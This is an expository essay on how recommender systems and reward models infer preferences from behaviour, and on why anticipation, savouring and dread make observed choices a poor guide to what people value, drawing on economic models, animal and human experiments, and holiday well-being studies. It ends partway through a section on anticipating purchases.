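# Learning human preferences when people value anticipation more than outcomes

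## How systems learn what people want from what they do

Preference learning fits a model of what people want to their choices, comparisons, ratings or corrections. Recommender systems use it to order the posts in a social media feed or the listings on a shopping site, and developers use it to train chatbots to give answers that human raters prefer. Most of this work assumes that people want what they choose, so that someone who picks a film wants to watch it and someone who looks at holiday houses wants a holiday. But the same behaviour can also come from the pleasure of looking forward to something, an urge the person does not enjoy satisfying, a liking for choosing itself, or a mistaken prediction of what they will enjoy.

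### The holiday browser's records

A person might open a rental site most evenings, look at cottages and flats for an hour, and book perhaps once a year. The site's record of this person is mostly a list of pages opened. *JourneyFormer* (Zha, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that ranks search results at Airbnb using a guest's history of listing views, booking requests, bookings, cancellations, reviews and customer-service tickets. Views make up 97.8% of these events. The history includes up to 200 views from the last 21 days and up to 80 other events from the last seven years. The engineers acknowledge that a view is weak evidence, because it might reflect real interest in booking, a comparison with another listing, or "random browsing". The history does not record how the guest felt while browsing.

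### From records to predictions

A feed recommender typically works in two steps. A model predicts how likely the person is to respond in various ways to each item it could show, and a formula then turns those predictions into a ranking. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a typical prediction step, the one used in LinkedIn's feed. Each appearance of a post on a member's screen can serve as a training example, labeled with whether the member then stayed on the post beyond a set time, liked it, commented, shared it, or did none of these.

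For the ranking step, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give the formula behind Instagram's feed, slightly simplified, as a weighted sum:

s(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + w₃p₃(c) + …

Here c is a candidate post, each p is a predicted response to it (the chance of a like, the chance of a save, the expected seconds of viewing), and each w is a weight. With invented weights of 1, 5 and 0.01, a post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a save and 8 expected seconds of viewing scores 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.28, so it ranks above any post with a lower score. Meta's engineers tune the weights in live experiments against a handful of top-level metrics. Much of such a score reflects the viewer's habits. On Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often the viewer has liked posts of any kind in the past.

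Platforms have come to rely more on behaviour and less on ratings. People give few ratings and differ in how they use the scale, whereas behavioural data is plentiful and shows what users do rather than what they say. Measures of behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits are called engagement. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube's early recommender used clicks as a primary signal, which rewarded misleading thumbnails and titles. YouTube later moved to watch time, on one account because it was a better sign that viewers found a video worth finishing.

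Airbnb's engineers aim for bookings rather than time spent browsing. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (Tan, Tang and colleagues, 2023) divides a successful booking into six steps: the guest clicks on a listing, engages with its page, opens the payment page and requests a reservation, the host accepts, and nobody cancels. The chance of a successful booking is the product of the chances of each step given the one before. With invented chances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is about 0.004, or four bookings for every thousand listings shown. Someone who spends evenings browsing holidays without booking raises the first two numbers but leaves the third near zero, so the product stays near zero. Tan and colleagues regard more clicks without more bookings as a bad sign, because each booking then takes the guest more effort.

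The holiday browser also has little effect on what such a model learns. Airbnb's earlier ranking model learned only from guests who booked, although those who didn't book outnumbered them roughly ten to one. *JourneyFormer*, too, trains only on searches that led to a booking within a week. The site therefore orders listings for this person largely by what bookers did. A feed based on viewing time would count the same evenings of browsing as a success, but neither score depends on whether the person enjoyed them.

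### Fitting a hidden reward to choices

A second family of methods tries to recover the quantity behind the choices. The researcher supposes that a person attaches some number, a utility or reward, to each option, and looks for the numbers that best explain what the person did. This requires a rule linking utility to choice, and the standard one makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its utility. For two options a and b:

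P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / [exp(βU(a)) + exp(βU(b))]

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose that on a free evening the holiday browser can look at rentals, with utility 2, or read a novel, with utility 1, and that β is 1. The exponentials of these utilities are 7.39 and 2.72, so the chance of looking at rentals is 7.39/10.11, or 73%. It would be 95% with β at 3 and 50% with β at 0. The chance depends on the difference between the utilities, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

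Reward learning applies the rule in reverse, estimating the gap in value from the person's choices. If the person looks at rentals on 73 evenings out of 100, and the researcher has set β to 1, the best estimate of the gap is 1. Computer scientists call the rule Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains that standard practice uses a single fixed β for the overall noisiness of people's feedback, and proposes letting it vary with the context. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several justifications for the rule, including that it makes the fewest assumptions beyond certain facts about the observed behaviour. The paper also objects that the rule treats every departure from the best choice as random error, when many human departures are systematic.

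Inverse reinforcement learning applies this idea to whole courses of action. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes one version. The algorithm starts with a range of candidate utility functions and predicts how an agent with each one would act if it chose every step by the exponential rule. It then assigns the most probability to the candidates that make the observed actions likely. An action's value includes the value of what it leads to, so opening a listing can rate highly because of the stay that may follow. For someone who seldom books, the algorithm has to explain the evenings of browsing by the value of looking itself, by a small chance of an excellent trip, or by noise.

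Learning from comparisons is the version that developers of chatbots use. A rater sees two answers and picks one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the usual model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, in which the chance of preferring answer 1 is

P(1 over 2) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))]

with r₁ and r₂ the rewards of the two answers. This is the exponential rule for two options with β set to 1. Fitting works by penalty. If the model currently gives the answers rewards of 2 and 1, it predicts the first with probability 0.73; the penalty is 0.31 if the rater agrees and 1.31 if not, and training adjusts the rewards to bring the total penalty down. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted reward while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour. Economists know the same formula as the binary logit model of choice,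 as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same form of rule for inverse reinforcement learning. It turns up at Airbnb too, where *JourneyFormer* spreads probability over all the listings in a search according to the exponentials of their scores.

Designers must also decide what the reward attaches to. Most work on comparisons of behaviour assumes that people judge a short clip by the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) find this assumption flawed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Summing rewards can favour a bad decision with a lucky result, such as buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. Their alternative scores how far each step falls short of the best decision available, and it predicted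 people's comparisons better in a simple grid-world task. Under either model, the days between buying the ticket and the draw matter only if the reward function assigns them some reward.

### Where revealed preference enters

All these methods rely on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they prefer. A company makes this assumption when it ranks listings by predicted clicks and describes the result as giving people what they want. It doesn't need the assumption to predict the clicks, because it can forecast that the holiday browser will open six listings tonight without any view on why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many papers on recommenders assume the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding. In reward learning, the assumption is part of the formula, because whatever makes an option more likely to be chosen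 is counted in U.

A model can therefore predict what people do without learning what they value. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could forecast each cigarette and still miss what this person values. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, makes a similar criticism of social media and asks researchers to distinguish between behaviour, preference and value. The assumption also matters morally. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, observe that the usual argument for recommenders measures users' welfare by whether their preferences are satisfied, and they reject that argument as incoherent.

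### Four kinds of utility

So far, "utility" has referred to several things that can differ. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish four of them in *Back to Bentham?*. Decision utility is the weight an option carries in a person's choice, as inferred from what they choose, and it is what the exponential rule recovers. Experienced utility is how good or bad life feels moment by moment. Predicted utility is how good a person expects an experience to be, and remembered utility is how good they later judge it to have been.

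Their opening example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is equally willing to use either toaster. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility, even though their experienced utilities differ greatly. A reward model fitted to a year of this patient's choices would assign both toasters the same reward, and it would predict the next choice as well as anyone could.

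People with normal memories make milder mistakes. Kahneman and colleagues report an experiment in which 32 participants held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt most of them, but less. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one. People remember an episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and its length matters very little, so the trial with more total pain left the better memory, and participants chose based on that memory.

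Experienced utility covers more than the outcome a person chose, such as the week in the cottage or the film watched. It also includes anticipatory utility, the good or bad feeling a person has now because of what they expect later. Kahneman and colleagues value whole stretches of time, such as a safari in Kenya together with the slide shows and storytelling afterwards, and they require the measure of each moment to include any effect of consumption still to come. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of looking forward to a holiday feels like +2 and an hour of the holiday itself like +3. Looking forward to it for an hour on each of two hundred evenings then adds up to 400, while a week away with 110 waking hours adds up to 330. Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where a separate value judgment has already made experienced utility the right standard, and they do not claim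 that it always is.

### Four readings of the holiday browser

Airbnb by default interprets a long search as careful shopping. Tan and colleagues report that guests often take weeks and dozens of searches to make a reservation, and under this interpretation the helpful response is to show them the right house sooner. This fits many people, but it fits poorly with someone who has searched most evenings for a year and booked once. There are four other possible explanations for that person's behavior.

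A person who spends an evening browsing holidays without booking one may enjoy looking forward to a trip. The photographs help them imagine a week by the sea, and they enjoy the evening more because of it. Economists call this pleasure savouring. If so, the person has already benefited from browsing, and the lack of a booking doesn't mean the search failed. A system that served this person well would keep showing them attractive, realistic trips and would not treat every evening without a booking as a problem to fix.

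Alternatively, the person may get little pleasure from these evenings. They feel a pull to open the site, scroll, and close it no happier. This is wanting without liking, or high decision utility with low experienced utility. In this case, a price-drop alert does harm if it sets off another hour of scrolling, while fewer prompts and an easy place to stop would help.

Someone else likes the browsing itself, including comparing kitchens, narrowing a list and finding an odd house on a cliff. They would enjoy it just as much if the houses were in a country they could never visit. They would benefit from variety and good filters but don't need help with booking.

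The last possibility is that the person misjudges how much they will enjoy the trip. The holiday browser looks at listings because they expect the trips to be wonderful, books one when they have the money, and comes home disappointed, then starts looking again with the same hopes. Predicted utility exceeds experienced utility, and a better supply of tempting listings makes the mistake more harmful. Information about how the stays turn out, including the person's own reviews of earlier ones, could help.

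A person's reason for browsing can change over an evening. They can open a site to enjoy daydreaming about Portugal and still be scrolling at midnight, when they no longer enjoy it.

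## How looking forward adds to the value of a choice

In some of the earliest economic writing on savouring, the nineteenth-century English economist W. S. Jevons observed that people look forward more keenly to a long holiday than to a short one, and more keenly the more they expect to enjoy it. The feeling grows slowly when departure is weeks away and fastest just before it. Jevons called this "anticipal pleasure" and thought people store up goods largely to obtain it. In 1789, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had already listed expectation among the sources of pleasure and pain.

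Later economists mostly left anticipation out. Their standard theory, discounted utility, shrinks the value of a future pleasure or pain by a fixed percentage for each day of delay, which implies that people should take pleasures as soon as possible and put off pains. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, pointed out that people often do the opposite, such as storing expensive champagne for years or asking for the first available dental appointment. The paper adds anticipation back into the theory.

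### What students would pay for a delayed kiss

Loewenstein asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now to get a kiss from a film star of their choice, to avoid a non-lethal electric shock, to gain $4, and to avoid losing $4 or $1,000. The students priced each event as happening immediately and after five different delays, assuming each time that it was certain to happen. The table shows the average prices for three of the events as multiples of the price for the immediate event.

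| Delay | Obtain the kiss | Avoid the shock | Gain $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 24 hours | 1.59 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 3 days | 1.78 | 1.01 | 0.74 |
| 1 year | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.46 |
| 10 years | 0.64 | 1.84 | 0.21 |

Only the money column falls with delay, although discounted utility predicts that every column should. The students valued the kiss most when it was three days away, and they would pay far more to avoid a shock in ten years than one today. Loewenstein chose the kiss because it is brief and easy to imagine, and because people have few reasons to delay it other than anticipation. A film star's kiss is as scarce in three days as it is now, and someone who wants to prepare for it would hardly need all three days. Money may be different because people can save or borrow it, so they need not enjoy it on the day it arrives.

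The survey is weak evidence about feelings. Nobody paid anything or received a kiss, and nobody measured how the students felt while waiting, so the answers show only what the students predicted they would want. The answers also varied a lot. The three-day figure for the kiss has a standard error of 0.49, so it is only 1.6 standard errors above 1. The shock answers have more support because Loewenstein cites experiments with real shocks that gave similar results. In one of them, rats tended to choose an immediate shock over a delayed one.

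Loewenstein also asked 37 people how much money they would want now for cleaning 100 hamster cages, an unpleasant three-hour job. On average, they wanted $30 to do it within a week and $37 to do it in a year. Under discounted utility, they should have asked for less to do the job in a year, but only two of the 37 did.

### Loewenstein's model

The model concerns one future outcome that is certain to happen. It starts at time T, lasts for a duration L, and gives utility at a constant rate U while it lasts. At any moment t before it starts, the person also gets anticipatory utility at the rate

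A(t) = (a/d) × U × [1 − exp(−dL)] × exp(−d(T − t))

The weight a measures how vividly the person can imagine the outcome. The decay rate d measures how quickly anticipation weakens as the outcome gets further away, so someone with a low d savours or dreads even distant events. In the formula, as in Jevons's description, anticipation increases with U and L, and rises faster and faster as T approaches.

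To value the outcome today, the person adds up the anticipation from now until T and the outcome itself, and discounts both at the ordinary rate r:

V = U × { (a/d) × [1 − exp(−dL)] × [exp(−rT) − exp(−dT)] / (d − r) + [1 − exp(−rL)] × exp(−rT) / r }

The term before the plus sign is savouring and the term after it is the outcome. Loewenstein assumes that d is larger than r, because most people save for a retirement that they do not yet savour or dread.

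A longer wait adds savouring but makes the outcome itself worth less today. Waiting is worthwhile if V rises as T moves away from zero, and differentiating V shows that this happens when

(a/d) × [1 − exp(−dL)] > 1 − exp(−rL)

For a very short pleasure, both sides are nearly proportional to L and the condition reduces to a > r. For a pleasure that lasts indefinitely, it becomes a > d, which is harder to satisfy. People should therefore postpone brief, vivid pleasures and start lasting ones at once. The signs reverse for pain, so people should get a brief, vivid pain over with and put off a lasting harm such as losing a leg.

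Suppose that r is 0.01, d is 0.5 and a is 0.2 per day. These numbers are invented. For a very short pleasure, the value relative to having it now simplifies to

a × [exp(−rT) − exp(−dT)] / (d − r) + exp(−rT)

| Delay in days | Anticipation | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 5.5 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 1.31 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
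| 60 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The best delay is about 5.5 days, when the pleasure is worth 31% more than it would be now. Beyond about 34 days, discounting removes more value than savouring adds. For a pleasure that lasts a week, the same parameters give a best delay of about 3.4 days and a gain of only 6%. Savouring is at least as strong in this case, but the week itself is worth much more, so delaying it loses more value.

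People can also try to change a. Photographs of a cottage presumably raise it for someone browsing for a holiday. Loewenstein describes school districts that raised it for car crashes by linking the idea of a crash to a physical jolt. Pupils rolled down a ramp on a wheeled chair that stopped suddenly at five miles an hour.

The person in this example discounts later utility by 1% a day. An observer who saw them choose to wait five days, and didn't know about savouring, would conclude that they prefer later utility. Dread causes the same confusion. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives a simpler model in which dread adds disutility equal to a fixed fraction of the loss per unit of time. At short delays, the apparent discount rate is the true rate minus that fraction. With a true rate of 5% and dread of 7.5%, the apparent rate is −2.5%, and the person takes the loss immediately.

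Savouring also makes the value of one outcome depend on what comes after it. Loewenstein asked 37 undergraduates to choose between a fancy French dinner this weekend and one next weekend, and 84% preferred to wait. When both options included a lobster dinner the weekend after that, 57% preferred the French dinner this weekend. A model that values each weekend separately and adds up the results cannot explain the switch, because the lobster dinner is the same in both options. On Loewenstein's account, looking forward to the lobster already makes next weekend pleasant, and the French dinner adds more pleasure in the emptier week before it.

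### Putting the date off again

Five and a half days later, the person in the worked example faces the same choice. Having the pleasure now is worth 1, and waiting another 5.5 days is worth 1.31, so they should postpone it again. Loewenstein calls this reverse time inconsistency, because the usual failure of planning is to take a pleasure too early. For example, children hoard Halloween sweets until they go stale, and adults say they badly need a holiday but keep saving their leave.

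Taken literally, the formula favours postponing a pleasure forever. Each round of postponement yields savouring worth 0.36, and if the person believed every new date, the discounted total over all rounds would be about 6.8 times the value of the pleasure they never have. Loewenstein answers that people would stop believing the new dates, because someone who has broken the last plan finds it hard to trust the next one, and they can't savour a pleasure they don't expect to have. Reservations and arrangements with friends also make plans harder to break.

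If someone's pleasure in an evening of browsing holidays depends on believing they will take a trip, they may occasionally need to take one to keep that pleasure going, unless they can keep their hopes up in some other way, such as by being too optimistic. Loewenstein suggests that savings can serve a similar purpose by giving people a "licence to savour" whatever the money could buy. Someone who can afford a holiday cottage may enjoy imagining it without a date in mind.

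### Dread is stronger than savouring

Later research has found that good and bad outcomes are not mirror images, as Loewenstein's equations treat them. In *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread*, Hardisty and Weber (2020) report three studies and twelve supplementary ones on the timing of pleasant and unpleasant events. Anticipation works against the usual desires to have good things now and to delay bad ones, but unequally, and the desire to have good things now remains stronger. In a related working paper, *Kisses vs. Shocks*, they found that thinking about a future pleasure is both pleasant and painful, whereas thinking about a future pain is mostly painful. People who enjoyed thinking about an event more also preferred a longer delay.

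The best evidence on how much stronger dread is than savouring comes from outside the laboratory. Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, used 17 annual waves of a British survey covering 13,969 people. Each year, respondents said whether they expected to be financially better or worse off a year later, and completed a 12-item well-being questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Compared with years when they expected no change, people's well-being was 0.58 points lower when they expected to be worse off and 0.09 points higher when they expected to be better off, which makes dread about six times as strong as savouring.

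Part of this gap arises because losses hurt more than gains please. When respondents reported that their finances had actually got worse or better, the effects were −1.06 and +0.52, a ratio of about two. Even after allowing for this, Dawson and Johnson conclude that dread is roughly three times as strong as savouring. That figure is uncertain because the questionnaire was designed to detect distress and the losses people expected may have been larger than the gains, though the researchers controlled for the following year's circumstances. An expected pay rise is also a poor stand-in for a holiday, since few people spend much time imagining a pay rise. Still, the survey gives little reason to assume that savouring is usually a large part of well-being, and Dawson and Johnson note that laboratory studies also tend to find plenty of dread and little savouring.

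### When the outcome is uncertain

People often look forward to things they may not get. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy (2001) extended economic theory to such cases in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*. Ordinary expected utility theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Caplin and Leahy apply the same procedure to states of mind, so the calculation includes what a person feels beforehand as well as what finally happens. The feeling can depend on the whole range of possible outcomes.

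Suppose the holiday browser has asked to book a cottage and the host will accept with probability p. Let h(p) be the pleasure of looking forward to the trip at those odds. If the host answers at once, the average pleasure is

p × h(1) + (1 − p) × h(0)

If the host answers only at the last moment, the value of looking forward is h(p). Suppose p is 0.5, h(1) is 10 and h(0) is 0, so that an early answer gives an average of 5. Someone who gets a lot of pleasure from a little hope might have an h(0.5) of 7, and would rather wait. If doubt spoils a person's daydreams, h(0.5) might be 3, and they would rather find out early. Neither person can use the answer for anything. Ordinary expected utility theory doesn't allow for such preferences, because the chance of getting the cottage is the same either way.

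The theory also implies that people may change their minds without learning anything new. Suppose that in January the person can choose between a confirmed cottage and a place on the waiting list for a villa. The cottage stay is worth 10 to them. The waiting list gives them an even chance of a stay worth 24 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 12 on average. Six months of looking forward to the cottage adds 5, while six months of uncertainty about the villa adds only 1, so in January they prefer the cottage by 15 to 13. By the day before departure, the six months are over whichever they chose. Only the outcomes still count, so they now prefer the villa by 12 to 10 and would switch if they could.

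Time inconsistency follows because anticipation counts when the person makes the plan but not when they carry it out. A person who foresees the switch can't feel secure about the cottage in January either, so they might reasonably pay for a booking they cannot change. Caplin and Leahy apply their theory to the stock market, where worry about a risky holding makes investors value it less. The economist Botond Kőszegi later worked out when such feelings have no detectable effect on choices.

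### Why surprising good news might be worth more

People and other animals often want to learn an uncertain outcome early, but the natural extension of Loewenstein's model gives them no reason to. It makes savouring proportional to the chance of getting the outcome, so early news doesn't change the average value of savouring. With the numbers used above, a person who waits 5.5 days for an even chance of the short pleasure gets savouring worth 0.18 if they don't know the result. If they learn it at the start, they get 0.36 half the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages 0.18.

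Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, suggest that surprise makes the difference. Their model values a coming reward with the same formula as the short pleasure above, but lets the weight on anticipation vary:

a = a₀ + c × |prediction error|

The prediction error is the difference between what the person expects after seeing a cue and what they expected before. The constant a₀ is the ordinary weight, and c sets the strength of the boost, which lasts for the whole wait. Suppose a reward worth 1 has a 50% chance of arriving, and we ignore savouring when calculating the error. Good news then produces an error of 0.5. If c is 0.4, a rises from 0.2 to 0.4, savouring after good news rises from 0.36 to 0.72, and early news is worth 0.36 on average instead of 0.18. A reward that was certain from the start gets no boost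 because it produces no prediction error. The formula uses the absolute value of the error so that unexpected bad news deepens dread.

In the full model, the prediction error includes savouring, so a larger boost increases the error, which increases the boost further. For most parameter values this feedback stabilises. In a later paper from the same group, *The value of what's to come*, Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues (2020) speculate that when it doesn't, the result might resemble addiction or compulsive gambling.

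### Pigeons that gave up food, and monkeys that wanted to know

The model explains why pigeons in earlier experiments sometimes chose a smaller chance of food when a cue told them early whether it would come. In one experiment, a bird could peck one of two coloured targets. After one colour, a cue immediately showed whether food would come, which it did half the time. After the other, food always came, so the cue told the bird nothing new. When the delay between cue and food was short, the birds tended to choose the certain food. As the delay grew, they shifted towards the 50% chance, giving up a good part of their food. In another experiment, most birds preferred an informative 50% chance to an uninformative 75% chance. Iigaya and colleagues took the idea of a boost from how the birds behaved while waiting. Some pecked enthusiastically after a cue told them that previously uncertain food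 was coming, but were much quieter when food had been certain all along.

The boost has to be large to produce this choice. In the worked example, a certain reward in 5.5 days is worth 1.31, so an even chance can match it only if each win is worth 2.61. The outcome supplies 0.95 of that, so surprise would have to raise savouring from 0.36 to about 1.67, nearly five times its original value. With a delay of one day, surprise would have to multiply savouring by more than eight, because savouring is then a smaller part of the total. In the model, the preference for the gamble therefore appears only when the wait is long enough. At much longer delays, discounting should bring the preference back to the certain food, but experimenters have not clearly observed this second reversal. The main experiment also reported results from only four birds, and they differed widely.

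Monkeys showed a clearer preference for advance information when they didn't have to sacrifice anything for it. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka offered macaques three targets that led to the same large or small drinks of water. A cue showing which drink was coming always followed one target, followed another half the time, and never followed the third. The monkeys strongly preferred the more informative targets. Neurons in the lateral habenula, a small brain region that responds to disappointing news about rewards, also responded to whether the animal received more or less information than it expected. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka concluded that animals value information in itself. Iigaya and colleagues reproduced both the choices and the neural responses using boosted savouring alone.

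### Testing the model on people

If early news is valuable because it improves the wait, people should want it more when the wait is longer. Iigaya and colleagues tested this on 14 heterosexual men. On each trial the men had a 50% chance of seeing an erotic picture after a delay, and they could choose to find out immediately whether it was coming. The researchers used pictures rather than money because people can enjoy pictures at once. The men were indifferent to early news when the delay was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, but clearly preferred it when the delay was 20 or 40 seconds.

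In that experiment each delay had its own block of trials, so the men's preferences might have changed simply because they had been doing the task longer. A second experiment, with 31 people, mixed delays of 1 to 40 seconds at random, and participants were told the delay and the odds at the start of each trial. They again preferred early news only at the longer delays, 20 and 40 seconds.

The fitted model suggested that the men disliked getting no picture about as much as they liked getting one. Early news therefore boosted savouring if a picture was coming and dread if not. Dread was concentrated close to the outcome, so it roughly cancelled savouring when the wait was short, but savouring outweighed it when the wait was long. The model fits the data, but the researchers gave "no picture" a negative value only because the fit required it. The experiments also offered the same chance of a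 picture whichever option people chose, so they did not test whether people, like the pigeons, would give up rewards for exciting news.

In the 2020 study, Iigaya and colleagues scanned the brains of 39 men and varied the odds from 5% to 95%. The men again preferred early news more strongly when the delay was longer. The researchers then used each man's choices to predict how his savouring would rise and fall during a wait, and looked for brain activity with the same time course. They found it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that many studies link to how much people value things. Activity there followed predicted savouring more closely than it followed the expected value of the picture.

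Activity in two other regions also fit the model. Activity in the dopamine-producing part of the midbrain matched the prediction error when the cue appeared. The hippocampus, which is involved in memory and imagining the future, responded to surprise and stayed more active throughout the wait after good news than after an uninformative cue. Men whose choices implied a larger boost tended to have stronger coupling between the hippocampus and the prefrontal region (correlation 0.37).

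These findings make it more plausible that waiting has a value of its own, separate from that of the reward, but they don't establish that the men enjoyed waiting. The researchers could not control what the men thought about in the scanner, and they rely on informal reports that good news made the wait more exciting. Someone who felt a strong, unpleasant craving for the picture might show a similar rise in activity. Waiting 40 seconds for a photograph may also have little in common with waiting several months for a holiday, so evidence from real trips and purchases matters.

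### Is information rewarding in itself?

People will pay for news they cannot use. In *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking*, Brydevall, Bennett and colleagues (2018) ran lotteries worth 20 cents or nothing and let participants pay to see cards that revealed the result early. Participants sometimes paid, even though this reduced their winnings. The researchers also recorded electrical brain activity from the scalp. One signal that usually shows whether a result is better or worse than expected responded separately to how much the cards changed the chance of winning and how much they reduced uncertainty. The researchers take this as support for the view that information has value of its own, but acknowledge that boosted savouring could produce a similar signal.

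A simple preference for information cannot explain why pigeons choose an even chance of food over certain food. The certain option leaves nothing to find out, so a bird that chooses the even chance creates uncertainty and gets no food half the time. A preference for information also does not explain why people care more about news when they have longer to wait for the outcome, since the cue removes the same amount of uncertainty however long the wait is. The savouring model explains both findings better.

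Savouring explains less well why people want bad news. If people wanted information only to savour it, they should avoid learning about losses, because the news would give them something to dread. *Curiosity or savouring?* (van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four lottery experiments. Participants saw a vase of red and blue marbles, each colour worth a sum of money they could win or lose, and reported how curious they were about which marble would come out. In the last experiment, they could see the result only by waiting an extra three to six seconds. They chose to wait on 55% of trials with gains and 36% of trials with losses. They were therefore more willing to wait to learn about gains, as savouring predicts, and they were less willing to wait when the possible losses were larger. But greater uncertainty made them more curious about both gains and losses.

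van Lieshout and colleagues conclude that people have two separate motives, a wish to reduce uncertainty and a preference for good news. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, though it leaves open whether reducing uncertainty is pleasant or merely a relief. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* reports that people in a similar lottery task were more curious but less happy when the result was more uncertain. Someone who keeps checking whether a host has accepted their booking may be enjoying the prospect of the trip, or may just want the waiting to end.

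## Holidays, purchases and lottery tickets as evidence of what anticipation is worth

The men in the brain-scanning experiments waited seconds for a picture, but people look forward to holidays for months. Over that time, even a mild pleasure could add up to more than the pleasure of the holiday itself, as in the invented example of two hundred evenings of browsing. To find out whether this happens, a researcher would need to measure how good people feel while they wait, how long the feeling lasts, and how good they feel once they get what they were waiting for. Most studies measure only one or two of these.

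### Before, during and after a holiday

*Vacationers Happier, but Most not Happier After a Holiday* (Nawijn, Marchand and colleagues, 2010) used a panel of Dutch adults who filled in a health questionnaire every eight weeks. Of the 1,530 people in the sample, 974 took a trip in the summer of 2006 and 556 did not. The questionnaire asked how often they had recently enjoyed their daily tasks, felt unhappy, and felt gloomy and dejected. Subtracting the average of the two negative answers from the positive one gives a score between −4 and 4.

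In the months before the trip, the holidaymakers' happiness averaged 2.25 and the others' averaged 2.07. The researchers controlled for income, health, extraversion and other differences between the groups. The gap was statistically significant but small, about 0.15 standard deviations, and was no longer significant after the trip. Nawijn and colleagues suggest that the holidaymakers may have been happier beforehand because they were looking forward to the trip.

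The figures only weakly support this explanation. According to the World Database of Happiness, the averages after the trip were 2.19 and 2.06, so the gap narrowed only from 0.18 to 0.13. If anticipation had caused the whole gap, most of it should have disappeared once the trip was over. People who go on holiday may simply be a little happier all year round. Participants also weren't asked how much they were looking forward to their trip.

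The holiday had little effect on happiness afterwards. People who called theirs "very relaxed" were happier than before for about two weeks, and the rest gained nothing lasting. Kroesen and Handy (2014) report that later studies also generally found that well-being returned to its old level soon after a holiday, although a research review described in the University of Georgia's *Vacations are good for employee well-being, and the effects are long lasting* found longer-lasting benefits.

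These results don't show how people felt during their holidays, because Nawijn and colleagues excluded the 142 people who were still away when the first post-summer questionnaire arrived. *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall* (Baucells and Bellezza, 2016) nevertheless cites the study as evidence that people are happier before a holiday than during it.

Researchers who questioned people during their holidays found the reverse. In *Effects of short vacations, vacation activities and experiences on employee health* (2011), 80 workers rated their health and well-being 0.62 standard deviations higher during a break of four or five days than two weeks before it. *The Psychologist* describes a series of studies of about 250 Dutch employees, including telephone interviews during their holidays, which also found a medium-sized improvement that disappeared within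 a week of their return to work. In *The Holiday happiness curve*, Nawijn (2010) asked 481 international tourists in the Netherlands about their mood that day. Their mood was high on average, lower in the first tenth of the trip, and highest in the long middle stretch.

The last days of waiting may even be unpleasant. SmarterTravel, a consumer travel site, describes another study by Nawijn in which employees' health and well-being fell between two weeks and one week before departure, as they tried to finish their work and get ready.

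Claims that anticipation beats the holiday often go back to an older study of the "rosy view", in which people expected to enjoy their trips more than they did at the time. Nawijn told SmarterTravel that this isn't a fair comparison, and that comparing people's emotions at each stage shows they feel much better on holiday than before it. Someone can expect a wonderful week in Portugal without getting any pleasure today from expecting it. The rosy view is therefore evidence of a forecasting error, and it doesn't show how much people enjoy looking forward to a trip.

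These studies also suggest how long a wait would have to be to match a holiday. Suppose that the whole gap of 0.15 before the Dutch summer trips was anticipation, and that people look forward to a short break just as much. Five days away at 0.62 a day come to 3.1, which equals about 21 days of anticipation at 0.15 a day. If anticipation explains only a third of the gap, the wait would have to be about nine weeks. The two studies used different questions, so this is a rough guide at best. A day of holiday seems to feel much better than a day of waiting for one, but a long wait could sometimes be worth as much in total as the holiday.

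### Looking forward to a concert or a coat

Research on purchases comes closer to the holiday browser's situation, because it includes purchases people have planned but not made. *Waiting for Merlot* (Kumar, Killingsworth and Gilovich, 2014) compared waiting for experiences, such as concerts, with waiting for possessions, such as clothes. The researchers first asked 97 students to think of either an experience or a possession they planned to buy soon, and to rate their anticipation from −4 (extremely unpleasant) to 4 (extremely pleasant). Experiences averaged 2.64 and possessions 1.37, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations.

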